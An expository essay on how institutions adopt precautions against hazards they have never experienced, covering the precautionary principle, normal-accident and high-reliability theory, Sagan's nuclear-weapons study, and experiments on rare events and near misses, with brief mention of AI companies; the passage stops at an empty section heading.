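# How institutions build caution against hazards they have never experienced

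## What counts as a hazard no one has experienced

Most safety rules follow accidents. After a crash or an explosion, investigators reconstruct what went wrong, and regulators and companies change their procedures. This method works only after a first accident, and only if the people concerned come through it well enough to learn from it. An *unexperienced hazard* is a possible serious harm that has never happened in the form people fear. There is no accident to investigate, and waiting for one may be intolerable. Some institutions have taken precautions anyway, despite the real sacrifices involved, while others have waited. Historians, organisation theorists and lawyers have studied why. The question now also matters for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, several of whose leaders warn of catastrophes that have not occurred.

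Organisation theorists long assumed that organisations learn by trial and error. According to the opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a book about organisations that run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, researchers became interested in groups for which "the first error was the last trial" because these groups did not fit that assumption.

### Three grades of novelty

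A hazard that "has never happened" may be new to one organisation, to a technology, or to everyone. A young airline that has never lost an aircraft can still read the investigations of other airlines' crashes. Developers of a first-of-its-kind medicine know that older drugs have damaged patients' livers, but nobody has yet taken theirs. In the third case, nobody has seen the harm anywhere. An example is damage to life on Earth by microbes from another planet, which space agencies guard against through what they call planetary protection.

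The evidence becomes less direct with each grade. The airline can study the event itself, which happened to someone else. The drug developer reasons by analogy with older molecules and must argue how closely the new one resembles them. The space agency relies on theory, calculation and what it can learn from microbes on Earth.

How novel a hazard looks also depends on how one describes it. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a review published by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), describes three types of threat identified by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Regular threats occur often enough for a standard response, irregular threats such as the Apollo 13 accident require improvisation, and "unexampled events" fall outside the responders' collective experience. Westrum's example of an unexampled event is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Yet hijackings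 and fires in tall buildings had happened before, and in 1945 a bomber flew into the Empire State Building by mistake. Calling a danger unprecedented, or denying that it is, involves choosing how specifically to describe it, and that choice often settles much of the argument.

Someone may have imagined a hazard that no one has experienced. The risk analyst Terje Aven treats surprise as relative to what somebody knows. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) distinguishes events that nobody knew about, events known to others but not to the people surprised, and events that people had thought of but judged too unlikely to matter. An institution can't take specific precautions against a danger nobody has thought of, so the most it can do is keep some general capacity to cope. The interesting failures and successes involve dangers that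 at least one person had described.

Thinking about an event beforehand seems to matter a good deal. SSM cites a NASA review of voluntary reports from flight crews, which found that crews handled more than 86 per cent of emergencies well when a checklist existed, but only about 7 per cent when none did. The gap probably overstates the effect of checklists, since emergencies with checklists are likely to be better understood, and pilots chose what to report.

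### Near misses, precursors and surrogate experience

An institution that has not experienced a disaster may still have something smaller to learn from. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, as when two airliners pass within metres of each other. A *precursor* is a smaller event or measurement that shows part of the path to a larger harm. The two categories overlap, and definitions of a precursor vary. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable situation". Carroll's *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004) defines precursors more strictly, as events that must occur for an accident to happen. The looser definition is useful because it also covers a slow trend in a measurement, where nothing has yet come close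 to going wrong.

Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program calculate how likely a real event at a nuclear power plant was to end in damage to the reactor core. If the event started an accident sequence, they calculate the probability of core damage given that start and any equipment failures that followed. If equipment was only out of order, they calculate how much the probability rose while it stayed that way. The NRC counts the event as a precursor when either figure reaches one in a million. Suppose a faulty backup generator raises the chance of core damage by one in 10,000 per year, and the fault lasts for a tenth of a year. The increase is one in 100,000, ten times the threshold. Most event reports never reach that calculation. Analysts screened out 141 of the 165 reports issued in 2024 at the first stage and examined the other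 24, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

This works because engineers have a detailed model of how a core gets damaged. Without such a model, they couldn't tell whether an odd reading was the start of a catastrophe or nothing. Tamuz (2004) writes in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that organisations have to untangle the relevant factors from "the snarled mesh of history". Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because people commonly find the missed signals after a catastrophe (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004, overview), but nobody goes back to count the equally odd readings that led nowhere.

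*Surrogate experience* is anything an institution uses in place of a disaster it has not had, such as another field's accident, a simulation, or a calculation. The NRC's probabilities are surrogate experience of a core meltdown for plants that have never had one. The weakness of surrogate experience is that an institution would need to have had the disaster to know how closely the substitute resembles it.

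### Rules, habits and beliefs

A *precautionary norm* is a shared rule or expectation of care that people adopt before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. It may be a statute or an informal understanding among colleagues. *Safety culture* is what an organisation's members habitually do, report and refuse to do about danger, as distinct from the written rules.

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Over the next few years, the group found that readers took the term to mean different things, so the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety gets the attention it warrants "as an overriding priority". The definition covers attitudes as well as conduct. The group expected everyone in the industry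 to say, "But this is what we do already", so it looked for tangible signs, such as whether a plant's stated policy puts safety above production schedules, or whether an independent internal unit scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. Even these signs can mislead, and the group insisted that good practices are not enough when people carry them out mechanically.

A rule, a habit and a belief in the danger can each exist without the others. Schein (2014), in a paper for an IAEA meeting, described hospitals that had a rule about hand-washing and doctors who knew it mattered, but where too few doctors washed their hands, even after persuasion campaigns. When somebody finally asked the doctors why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, and easy-to-use hand-washing boxes were installed widely. Making hand-washing easier helped, with no sign that anyone's beliefs had changed.

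The history of asbestos shows that people can believe in a hazard without having effective rules or habits to guard against it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case histories, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. A century later, the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes. Rules and habits can also exist without belief. A technician with no view about the danger may complete every check because an auditor will look at the form. A laboratory may decline a type of experiment because its senior people always have, though no document forbids it. A published policy is therefore weak evidence about daily work, and a staff survey that finds sincere worry is weak evidence about either policy or daily work.

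### The precautionary principle in two forms

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to make a general rule of taking caution before a hazard is proven. It has roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s and now has many wordings, which fall roughly into a weak form and a strong one.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is usually cited from Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one argument for delay but does not require a government to take any particular action. A government can still argue that the threatened damage is not serious or irreversible, or that the proposed measures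 are not cost-effective.

The strong form changes who must supply the evidence, known as the *burden of proof*. A meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up the *Wingspread Statement* in January 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold, whereas previously an opponent had to show danger up to some threshold. The article rejects the reading, sometimes held by critics, that the proponent must show the activity is certain to be safe. The main dispute is then over where to set the threshold.

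Moving the burden of proof also affects how much is learned about a hazard. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to test it, but if it must show safety first, it has a reason to run the tests. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle* (Sachs, 2011) gives the example of American chemicals law, which required no routine risk assessment at the time (Congress revised it in 2016). Basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday goods such as cookware and toys.

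The standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A slow, careful drug regulator protects some patients from bad medicines but deprives others of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

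Sunstein illustrates the point with arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, leaving the limit at 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the strong principle requires the proposed limit of 10. But the tighter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Expensive regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one estimate, this effect causes one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the tighter limit. Another estimate, one death per $50 million, would mean four. Sunstein endorsed none of these figures, but his argument holds if they are merely possible, because the strong principle requires action against possible harms. He therefore concludes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction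 at all".

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that this objection is a caricature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall answers that it rests on two assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most actual wordings mention serious harm, and in many historical cases the two risks were far from equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test: a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also condemn. Stephen Gardiner argues that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could end unacceptably, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

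These replies succeed, I think it is fair to say of them, only by giving up the version that Sunstein attacked.

The narrower principle that remains covers severe harms where much more is at stake on one side than on the other. Gardiner's last condition is the hard one to meet for a technology that people want. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, had this difficulty with AI. It could not judge whether suffering the harms or forgoing the benefits would be worse, and concluded that the principle probably offers little help.

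Governments and firms have repeatedly cited missing proof as a reason to wait, which makes it hard to believe the opposite complaint about the weak form, that everyone already complies with it. According to the preface to the European Environment Agency's histories, however, misplaced certainty that there was no harm was more to blame than waiting for proof.

### What would show that caution came first

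Institutions like to describe themselves as careful, so a claim that caution preceded harm needs dated evidence. A rule counts if it dates from before anyone had shown the harm to occur. The NRC's precursor programme shows why the dates matter. The National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) records that such work was recommended in 1978, but that the commission set up the programme only in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

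Rules are easy to write, however, so spending is better evidence of caution, particularly when it goes on equipment or staff that would be useless if the danger were imaginary. Giving up an activity is stronger evidence still, as when an organisation decides not to run an experiment, withdraws a product or agrees to a moratorium (a temporary halt). Such a sacrifice can also have other explanations, since a company may drop a product that was losing money anyway and call the decision prudence.

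The European Environment Agency observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to somebody, while the costs of inaction are diffuse and arrive late. The benefits of prevention may leave no trace. If the disaster never comes, the absence of an accident alone doesn't show whether the precaution worked or the warning was a false alarm.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Theories of organisational learning suggest what might make people careful without a disaster, but a plausible mechanism may be rare or weak in practice. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a near miss on the next decision, but they involve small stakes and short horizons. Statistical studies follow real organisations, but they need accidents frequent enough to count, so they cannot directly examine the third grade of novelty. Detailed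 histories can establish who knew what, when they knew it, and what they gave up. The agency used this method, dating the early warnings in each case and tracing what people did with them. But it chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so its cases cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. Comparing cases with different outcomes helps with that, although the cases are few and differ in many respects at once. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly published commitments and conduct that outsiders can partly check, and it is most useful when it shows a company giving something up to keep a commitment.

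## Theories of how organisations learn about events that have not happened

An organisation that has never had the disaster it fears has a sample of zero to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz examined how organisations learn from so little history, and what tends to go wrong when they try, in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991).

### Stretching a small sample

The simplest remedy is to learn more from the events that do happen. When a hospital reviews an unexpected death, the staff can go back over each decision that led to it, hear from the nurses as well as the surgeon, and judge their conduct by more than one standard. March and colleagues describe this as experiencing an event more richly. Some of that experience comes before the outcome. A company making its first takeover finds out how its directors argue, and what they overlook, long before anyone knows whether the purchase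 succeeded. Preparing for a disaster can also teach an organisation about itself, though not about the disaster.

Organisations also treat near misses as data. The reasoning is that history is one draw from many possible histories. If a gust of wind would have brought two passing airliners together, then the collision that did not occur belongs in the airline's evidence almost as much as the safe landing that did. Near collisions greatly outnumber collisions, so the sample grows. What it means is less clear, because the same near miss shows both that the danger was real and that the crew coped with it. (Experimenters have since tested which of these lessons people prefer to draw.)

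Finally, an organisation can simulate histories that never came close to happening. Military staffs play war games, and engineers calculate the odds of a meltdown, as the NRC does with its precursors. The further a simulated history is from anything on record, the more the result depends on the model, which may be wrong.

March and colleagues see a conflict between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. People who work together need a shared and stable account of their experience, since a crew that disagrees about what an alarm means cannot respond to it. But once they settle on an account, they are less likely to notice that it is mistaken. Where accidents are frequent, an event soon contradicts a false account. Where there have been none, an organisation can agree for decades on almost anything, including that the danger is imaginary or that its precautions would work.

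Beck and Plowman (2009) suggest in *The Role of Middle Managers in Animating and Guiding Organizational Interpretation* that middle managers can ease the conflict. Because these managers hear from both the front line and the executives, they can encourage differing interpretations early on and combine them later. The paper's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, where middle managers played no meaningful part at any stage of interpreting what was happening.

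In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, Starbuck (2009) argues that people notice how peculiar a rare event was and how much outside interference contributed to it, so they easily conclude that it holds no general lesson. Rare events also make people uncertain. Some respond by gathering data or acting cautiously, and others by wishful thinking or playing to an audience. Their reactions depend most on what they already believed and how strongly. People who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn, and even good evidence may have no effect on them. When a hazard has produced no events at all, there is very little evidence to challenge prior beliefs. An organisation whose founders fear a particular catastrophe is therefore likely to behave quite differently from a similar one whose founders do not, and experience is unlikely to correct either.

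### What a clean record can show

*Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) contrasts treating rare events as unusual experiences to make sense of with treating them as probabilities. Organisations often misjudge how much reassurance to take from an unbroken safety record, and the probabilistic approach gives an exact answer.

If every trial of an activity carries the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the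 formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, provided they have done it more than 30 times.

After 300 trials without an accident, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, about one in twenty runs of 300 trials would still pass without an accident. That limit may reassure a surgeon, but it should not reassure anyone whose accident could kill thousands of people. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without an accident.

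The record is even less useful for comparing small risks with each other. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a run of 300 trials will have no failures 97 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in a million, the figure is 99.97 per cent. A run without failures is therefore almost no help in telling which rate is the true one, although the first is a hundred times as dangerous. The formula also overstates what the record shows, because it assumes that the last trial resembles the first. For example, a rocket maker that enlarges the engine before every launch has only one trial of each engine.

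The true rate may be far below 3/*n*. People who know the machinery may have good reason to think so, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that they should include that knowledge openly in the calculation. They write that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

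Estimates of the risk of the rarest catastrophes depend almost entirely on what people believed at the start, much as Starbuck describes. For example, one engineer may start with a belief equivalent to having seen one accident in 100 trials, and another with a belief equivalent to having seen one in 10,000. By the usual Bayesian arithmetic, 300 trials without an accident lower the first engineer's estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400, but lower the second's only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,300.

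### Normal accidents and high reliability

If an organisation's record can't show whether it is safe, one has to look at how it works. Sociologists who did so reached opposite conclusions.

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain its two main ideas. A system is *interactively complex* when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. It is *tightly coupled* when its parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures that would be harmless separately will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. But Perrow attributed most accidents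 to a major failure that somebody could have prevented, and only "a substantial minority" to unexpected interactions, in a passage reproduced in the retrospective *Barry Turner*.

Perrow also thought that adding safety devices could make a system more dangerous, because each device adds a part that can interact with the others. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious.

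Perrow's approach is especially attractive for hazards nobody has experienced because it does not need an accident to learn from. An analyst can predict trouble by inspecting a design, and if Perrow is right, careful staff will not be enough to prevent it. But he did not say when accidents would happen, so decades without one do not refute him, and the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, among others, has found complexity and coupling hard to measure separately. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. They can limit the damage from a disaster without foreseeing every cause, as they do by equipping ships with lifeboats.

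The rival school began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that they had noticed some dangerous operations went wrong far less often than expected. They set out to watch these *high-reliability organisations* at work, starting with American air traffic control, the electricity operations of a Californian utility, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

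*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that the steep military hierarchy on aircraft carriers flattened during flight operations. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying on seeing something dangerous, without first asking a superior. Sailors who did this were often publicly congratulated if they were right and were not punished if they were wrong. Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* later condensed the field's findings into five habits: dwelling on failures, including small ones; distrusting simple explanations; watching daily operations closely; keeping some capacity to improvise; and letting whoever knows most take charge in a crisis, regardless of rank.

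Karl Weick argued that high-reliability organisations replace trial and error with imagination, simulations, stories and other people's experience, which lets people become careful about a disaster they have never had. Bourrier points out that the original research counted an organisation as high-reliability only if society demanded that it operate without failures, a condition later enthusiasts tended to forget. Passengers who are afraid of air crashes have an obvious reason to make that demand, but it is harder to see who would make it about a catastrophe that much of the public has never heard of or does not believe in.

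Dulac and colleagues doubt that the Berkeley findings apply to Perrow's kind of system. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, NASA flew the space shuttle, which had just over 4,000 critical components, with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a flight despite a potential problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Institutions usually have similarly incomplete knowledge of a hazard that nobody has experienced.

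### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated these two lines of research as competing theories, calling one pessimistic and the other optimistic, and tested both on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a long series of dangerous incidents in the archives, even though the arsenal ought to have been a good case for the optimists. It had backup systems, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason for care, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

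A bomber crash in Greenland in January 1968 supports Perrow's worry about safety devices. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule so that, if contact with the base failed, the crew could report whether there had been an attack. A bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and set off a nuclear explosion, a precaution against false alarms would have produced the same signs as an attack.

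Sagan reads such incidents as evidence that luck and individual good sense averted disaster. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that somebody noticed the error each time, as one would expect in a reliable organisation. As with other near misses, the same incidents can support either view. An accidental nuclear war would settle the question, but it might leave nobody to record the result.

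Sagan's evidence about learning is harder for high-reliability theorists to explain away. They expect organisations to study their near misses eagerly, but the one Sagan examined often did not, despite having strong reasons to. He found that incomprehension, political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from the incidents.

La Porte denied that the theories were competitors and said his work continued Perrow's. Perrow rejected the connection and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied.

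### Whether reliability needs failures

Carrier crews became reliable late. According to the Naval Safety Command, American naval aviation had 13,201 serious mishaps outside combat in 1945, which destroyed 6,497 aircraft and killed 3,171 pilots and aircrew. That was a rate of 83.3 per 100,000 flight hours, and in 1953 the rate was still 51.2. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These numbers cover all naval flying, and better aircraft must account for some of the improvement, but the Navy plainly learned amid thousands of crashes. It could learn that way because no single crash threatened the Navy itself. The result is not permanent either. *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (Everstine, 2025) reported 11 flight mishaps of the most serious class by that point in the year.

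The Berkeley researchers' observations on board fit this history. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors" because they listed actions that had ended badly and included little on how to do the job well. When jets and angled flight decks arrived after the Second World War, no manual explained how to combine them with existing routines, and crews worked it out at sea. Even parking aircraft on the deck of a slightly different ship took trial and error. The Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

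Weick's substitutes for experience might make some of this unnecessary. The best support for that among the Berkeley cases is probably the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which the group added later. It began commercial operation in 1985 and had no meltdown of its own, but its operators could learn from Three Mile Island and from the steady supply of minor faults that a nuclear plant produces. High-reliability practice can apparently arise, then, in an organisation that has not had a catastrophe, but the Berkeley cases do not show it arising in one that had neither frequent small failures nor another organisation's large failure to learn from.

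Some of the habits depend on failures more than others do. An organisation can give junior staff the authority to stop work from its first day, since that requires only a willingness to accept unnecessary stops, not knowledge of what will go wrong. But it cannot dwell on failures until some have occurred. An organisation facing a hazard it has never experienced could therefore copy the visible practices early and still have no way to tell whether it was paying attention to the right things.

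### Incubation

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that small failures generally precede disasters, and that people misread them. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), published six years before Perrow's main book, grew out of a study of three British public inquiries. One concerned Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Residents had complained about the waste heaps for years.

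In Barry Turner's theory, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an *incubation period*, often lasting several years, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate without anyone grasping what they mean. An incident eventually sets off the disaster and exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs and precautions.

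Turner gave several reasons why people miss the warning signs. They hold rigid assumptions, dismiss complaints from outsiders, and are reluctant to fear the worst. A conspicuous lesser problem can distract them from the larger one. They also break outdated safety rules without anyone objecting. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, sorts such difficulties into blind spots, denial of risk, and organisational structures that impede information. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a closely related process at NASA, which she called the "normalisation of deviance".

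Turner suggested that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same considerations. Here agreement again conflicts with accuracy, and power adds to the problem because powerful groups largely decide which hazards an organisation recognises.

Turner is more hopeful than Perrow in one respect, because a disaster that takes years to develop leaves time to stop it. By this theory, signs of a hazard that an organisation has never experienced may appear in outsiders' complaints and in broken rules that no longer bother anyone. But the theory also holds that organisations revise their precautions mainly after a disaster, so caution beforehand should be unusual, and most likely where outsiders have enough standing to make an organisation listen.

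Perrow pointed out that hindsight weakens this evidence, as it does with precursors, because investigators examine only the systems that failed. Most large organisations probably have outdated rules and ignored complaints at any given time. Without knowing how many of them later have disasters, nobody can tell an incubating disaster from ordinary disorder.

### Plans that cannot work

An organisation can also respond to a hazard it has never experienced by writing a plan for it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke examined plans for cleaning up 10 million gallons of oil from the open sea, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and rebuilding society after a nuclear war. He called them *fantasy documents* because they had little or no basis in experience and served mainly to convince audiences that experts had the danger under control. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear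 war specified who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Guillén (2001) recounts in a review of the book that members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters after such a war.

Most of these plans looked more sensible than that because, Clarke explains, planners likened the unknown disaster to a familiar one. Electricity companies regularly restore power after storms, so they based their nuclear accident plans on their storm plans. The comparison made an uncertainty that nobody could estimate look like an acceptable risk. It also hid the differences between the two. After a reactor accident, for instance, emergency workers may look after their own families instead of reporting for duty.

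Surrogate experience works by the same kind of comparison, so Clarke's warning applies to every method of learning from events that have not happened. He does not reject planning, and describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. He is less clear about the effects of unrealistic plans. Guillén notes that Clarke sometimes treats them as having no effect on daily work and elsewhere says that they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they do reduce vigilance, but wants better evidence.

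Clarke attributes these documents to outside pressure as well as to scheming executives. Regulators, courts, local governments and protesters all press for a plan, and an organisation that must have one will produce one. This complicates high-reliability theory, which relies on outside pressure to make organisations careful. The same pressure may produce either real care or a reassuring document, depending perhaps on whether outsiders can check the result. Regulators can count mid-air collisions and hold air traffic controllers accountable for them, but nobody can similarly check a plan for delivering the post after a nuclear war, or most plans for hazards that have never occurred.

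## Experiments and statistics on rare events, near misses and other people's accidents

Psychologists can measure how people treat a small chance of losing money, because the hazard is mild enough to try out on volunteers. Statisticians can track what happens at coal mines after a miner dies, because such deaths are frequent enough to leave long records. The results give some idea of what kind of experience makes people careful and how long they stay careful.

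### Reading the odds and sampling them

A person can learn about a risk from a description, such as the leaflet in a medicine packet, or by doing something repeatedly and seeing what happens. Until the early 2000s, experimenters almost always studied learning from descriptions. One review covered 226 choices between a gamble and a sure thing of equal average value, and the experimenters had described the odds in every one. People who read the odds tend to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they are.

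In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found that sampling has the opposite effect. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three problems each from a set of six. Each problem was a choice between two options. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press drew one outcome from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point. In each group, 25 students answered each problem.

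In the problem most like a safety decision, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss resembles the cost of a precaution and is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if those who sampled neglected rare events. The difference was statistically significant in five problems.

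Most of the neglect of rare outcomes came from small samples. The median student pressed the two buttons 15 times in total, about seven times each, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students who sampled had seen the loss less often than expected. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13.

Larger samples have the same problem with rarer events. Suppose an activity carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident each time, and many people have each done it 50 times. The chance of having had no accident is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so roughly 60 per cent of them have had none. Another 31 per cent have had exactly one and, going by their own record, would put the risk at 1 in 50, twice its true value. The remaining 9 per cent or so have had more than one. The average of all these estimates is correct,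 but if these people were companies voting on a safety rule, most would have had no accident of their own to cite.

Students also gave more weight to recent draws than to early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Because a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, even someone with a long record may give it too little weight.

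Researchers have argued over how much sampling error explains the underweighting of rare events. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it explains the effect, because people with small samples usually see too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the only cause. An industry can largely solve the problem by pooling its accident records if small samples are the only cause. But if people also discount rare events that they have seen or know about, they will remain too relaxed even with the full record in front of them.

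Later experiments on repeated choices favour the second possibility. People chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and they knew the odds from the start. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they tended to prefer the gamble. A 1-in-20 event has a 77 per cent chance of not occurring in five rounds, so most of them had probably not seen the loss of 20, and those few rounds influenced them more than the stated odds.

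Hertwig and colleagues suggest that some disagreements between doctors and parents could arise because parents judge a rare risk from statistics, while doctors judge it largely from experience. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents may read that figure and worry, while a doctor who knows the same figure has probably given the vaccine for years without seeing a seizure. An engineer who calculates a plant's risks and an operator who has spent ten years in the control room without an accident may well disagree for the same reason.

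The experimenters counted any outcome with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, and their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5 per cent. Few people would call a catastrophe rare if it had a 2.5 per cent chance of happening.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Pressing a button either produces the loss or doesn't, but real operations also produce near misses, which March and colleagues thought could support two opposite lessons. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested which lesson people draw. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed clearly from the rating after a failure.

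In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to choose a risky option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. They say a history of near misses made the danger feel smaller.

Becoming more confident after a near miss is a mistake if the odds are fixed and known, because a lucky escape does not change them. Outside the laboratory, the odds are usually uncertain, and an escape may be weak evidence that the system copes better than anyone thought. The experiments therefore show a real error, but in a simpler situation than most organisations face.

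Dillon and Tinsley continued the work with Matthew Cronin in 2012, studying people with different levels of real expertise in three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Schneier (2015) reproduces their summary in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be seen either way, and an account on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

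The writer of an incident report therefore has a good deal of influence. An engineer can truthfully write either that the backup valve held or that only one valve prevented a fire. The experiments suggest that readers of the first version will take more risks than readers of the second.

Close-call statistics cannot always be used to decide which version is right, and even an agreed rate would leave both readings open. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of ground-radar data from four American airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. Atlanta had 21 situations in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, out of 253,360 aircraft interactions. Minneapolis–St Paul had six out of 64,607. The rate was therefore about 8.3 close calls per 100,000 interactions in Atlanta and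 9.3 in Minneapolis, although the university reports that Atlanta's aircraft were in near-collision conditions 31 per cent more often. Memphis had only five close calls, but its rate was about 30 per 100,000.

### Airlines and the near misses they ignore

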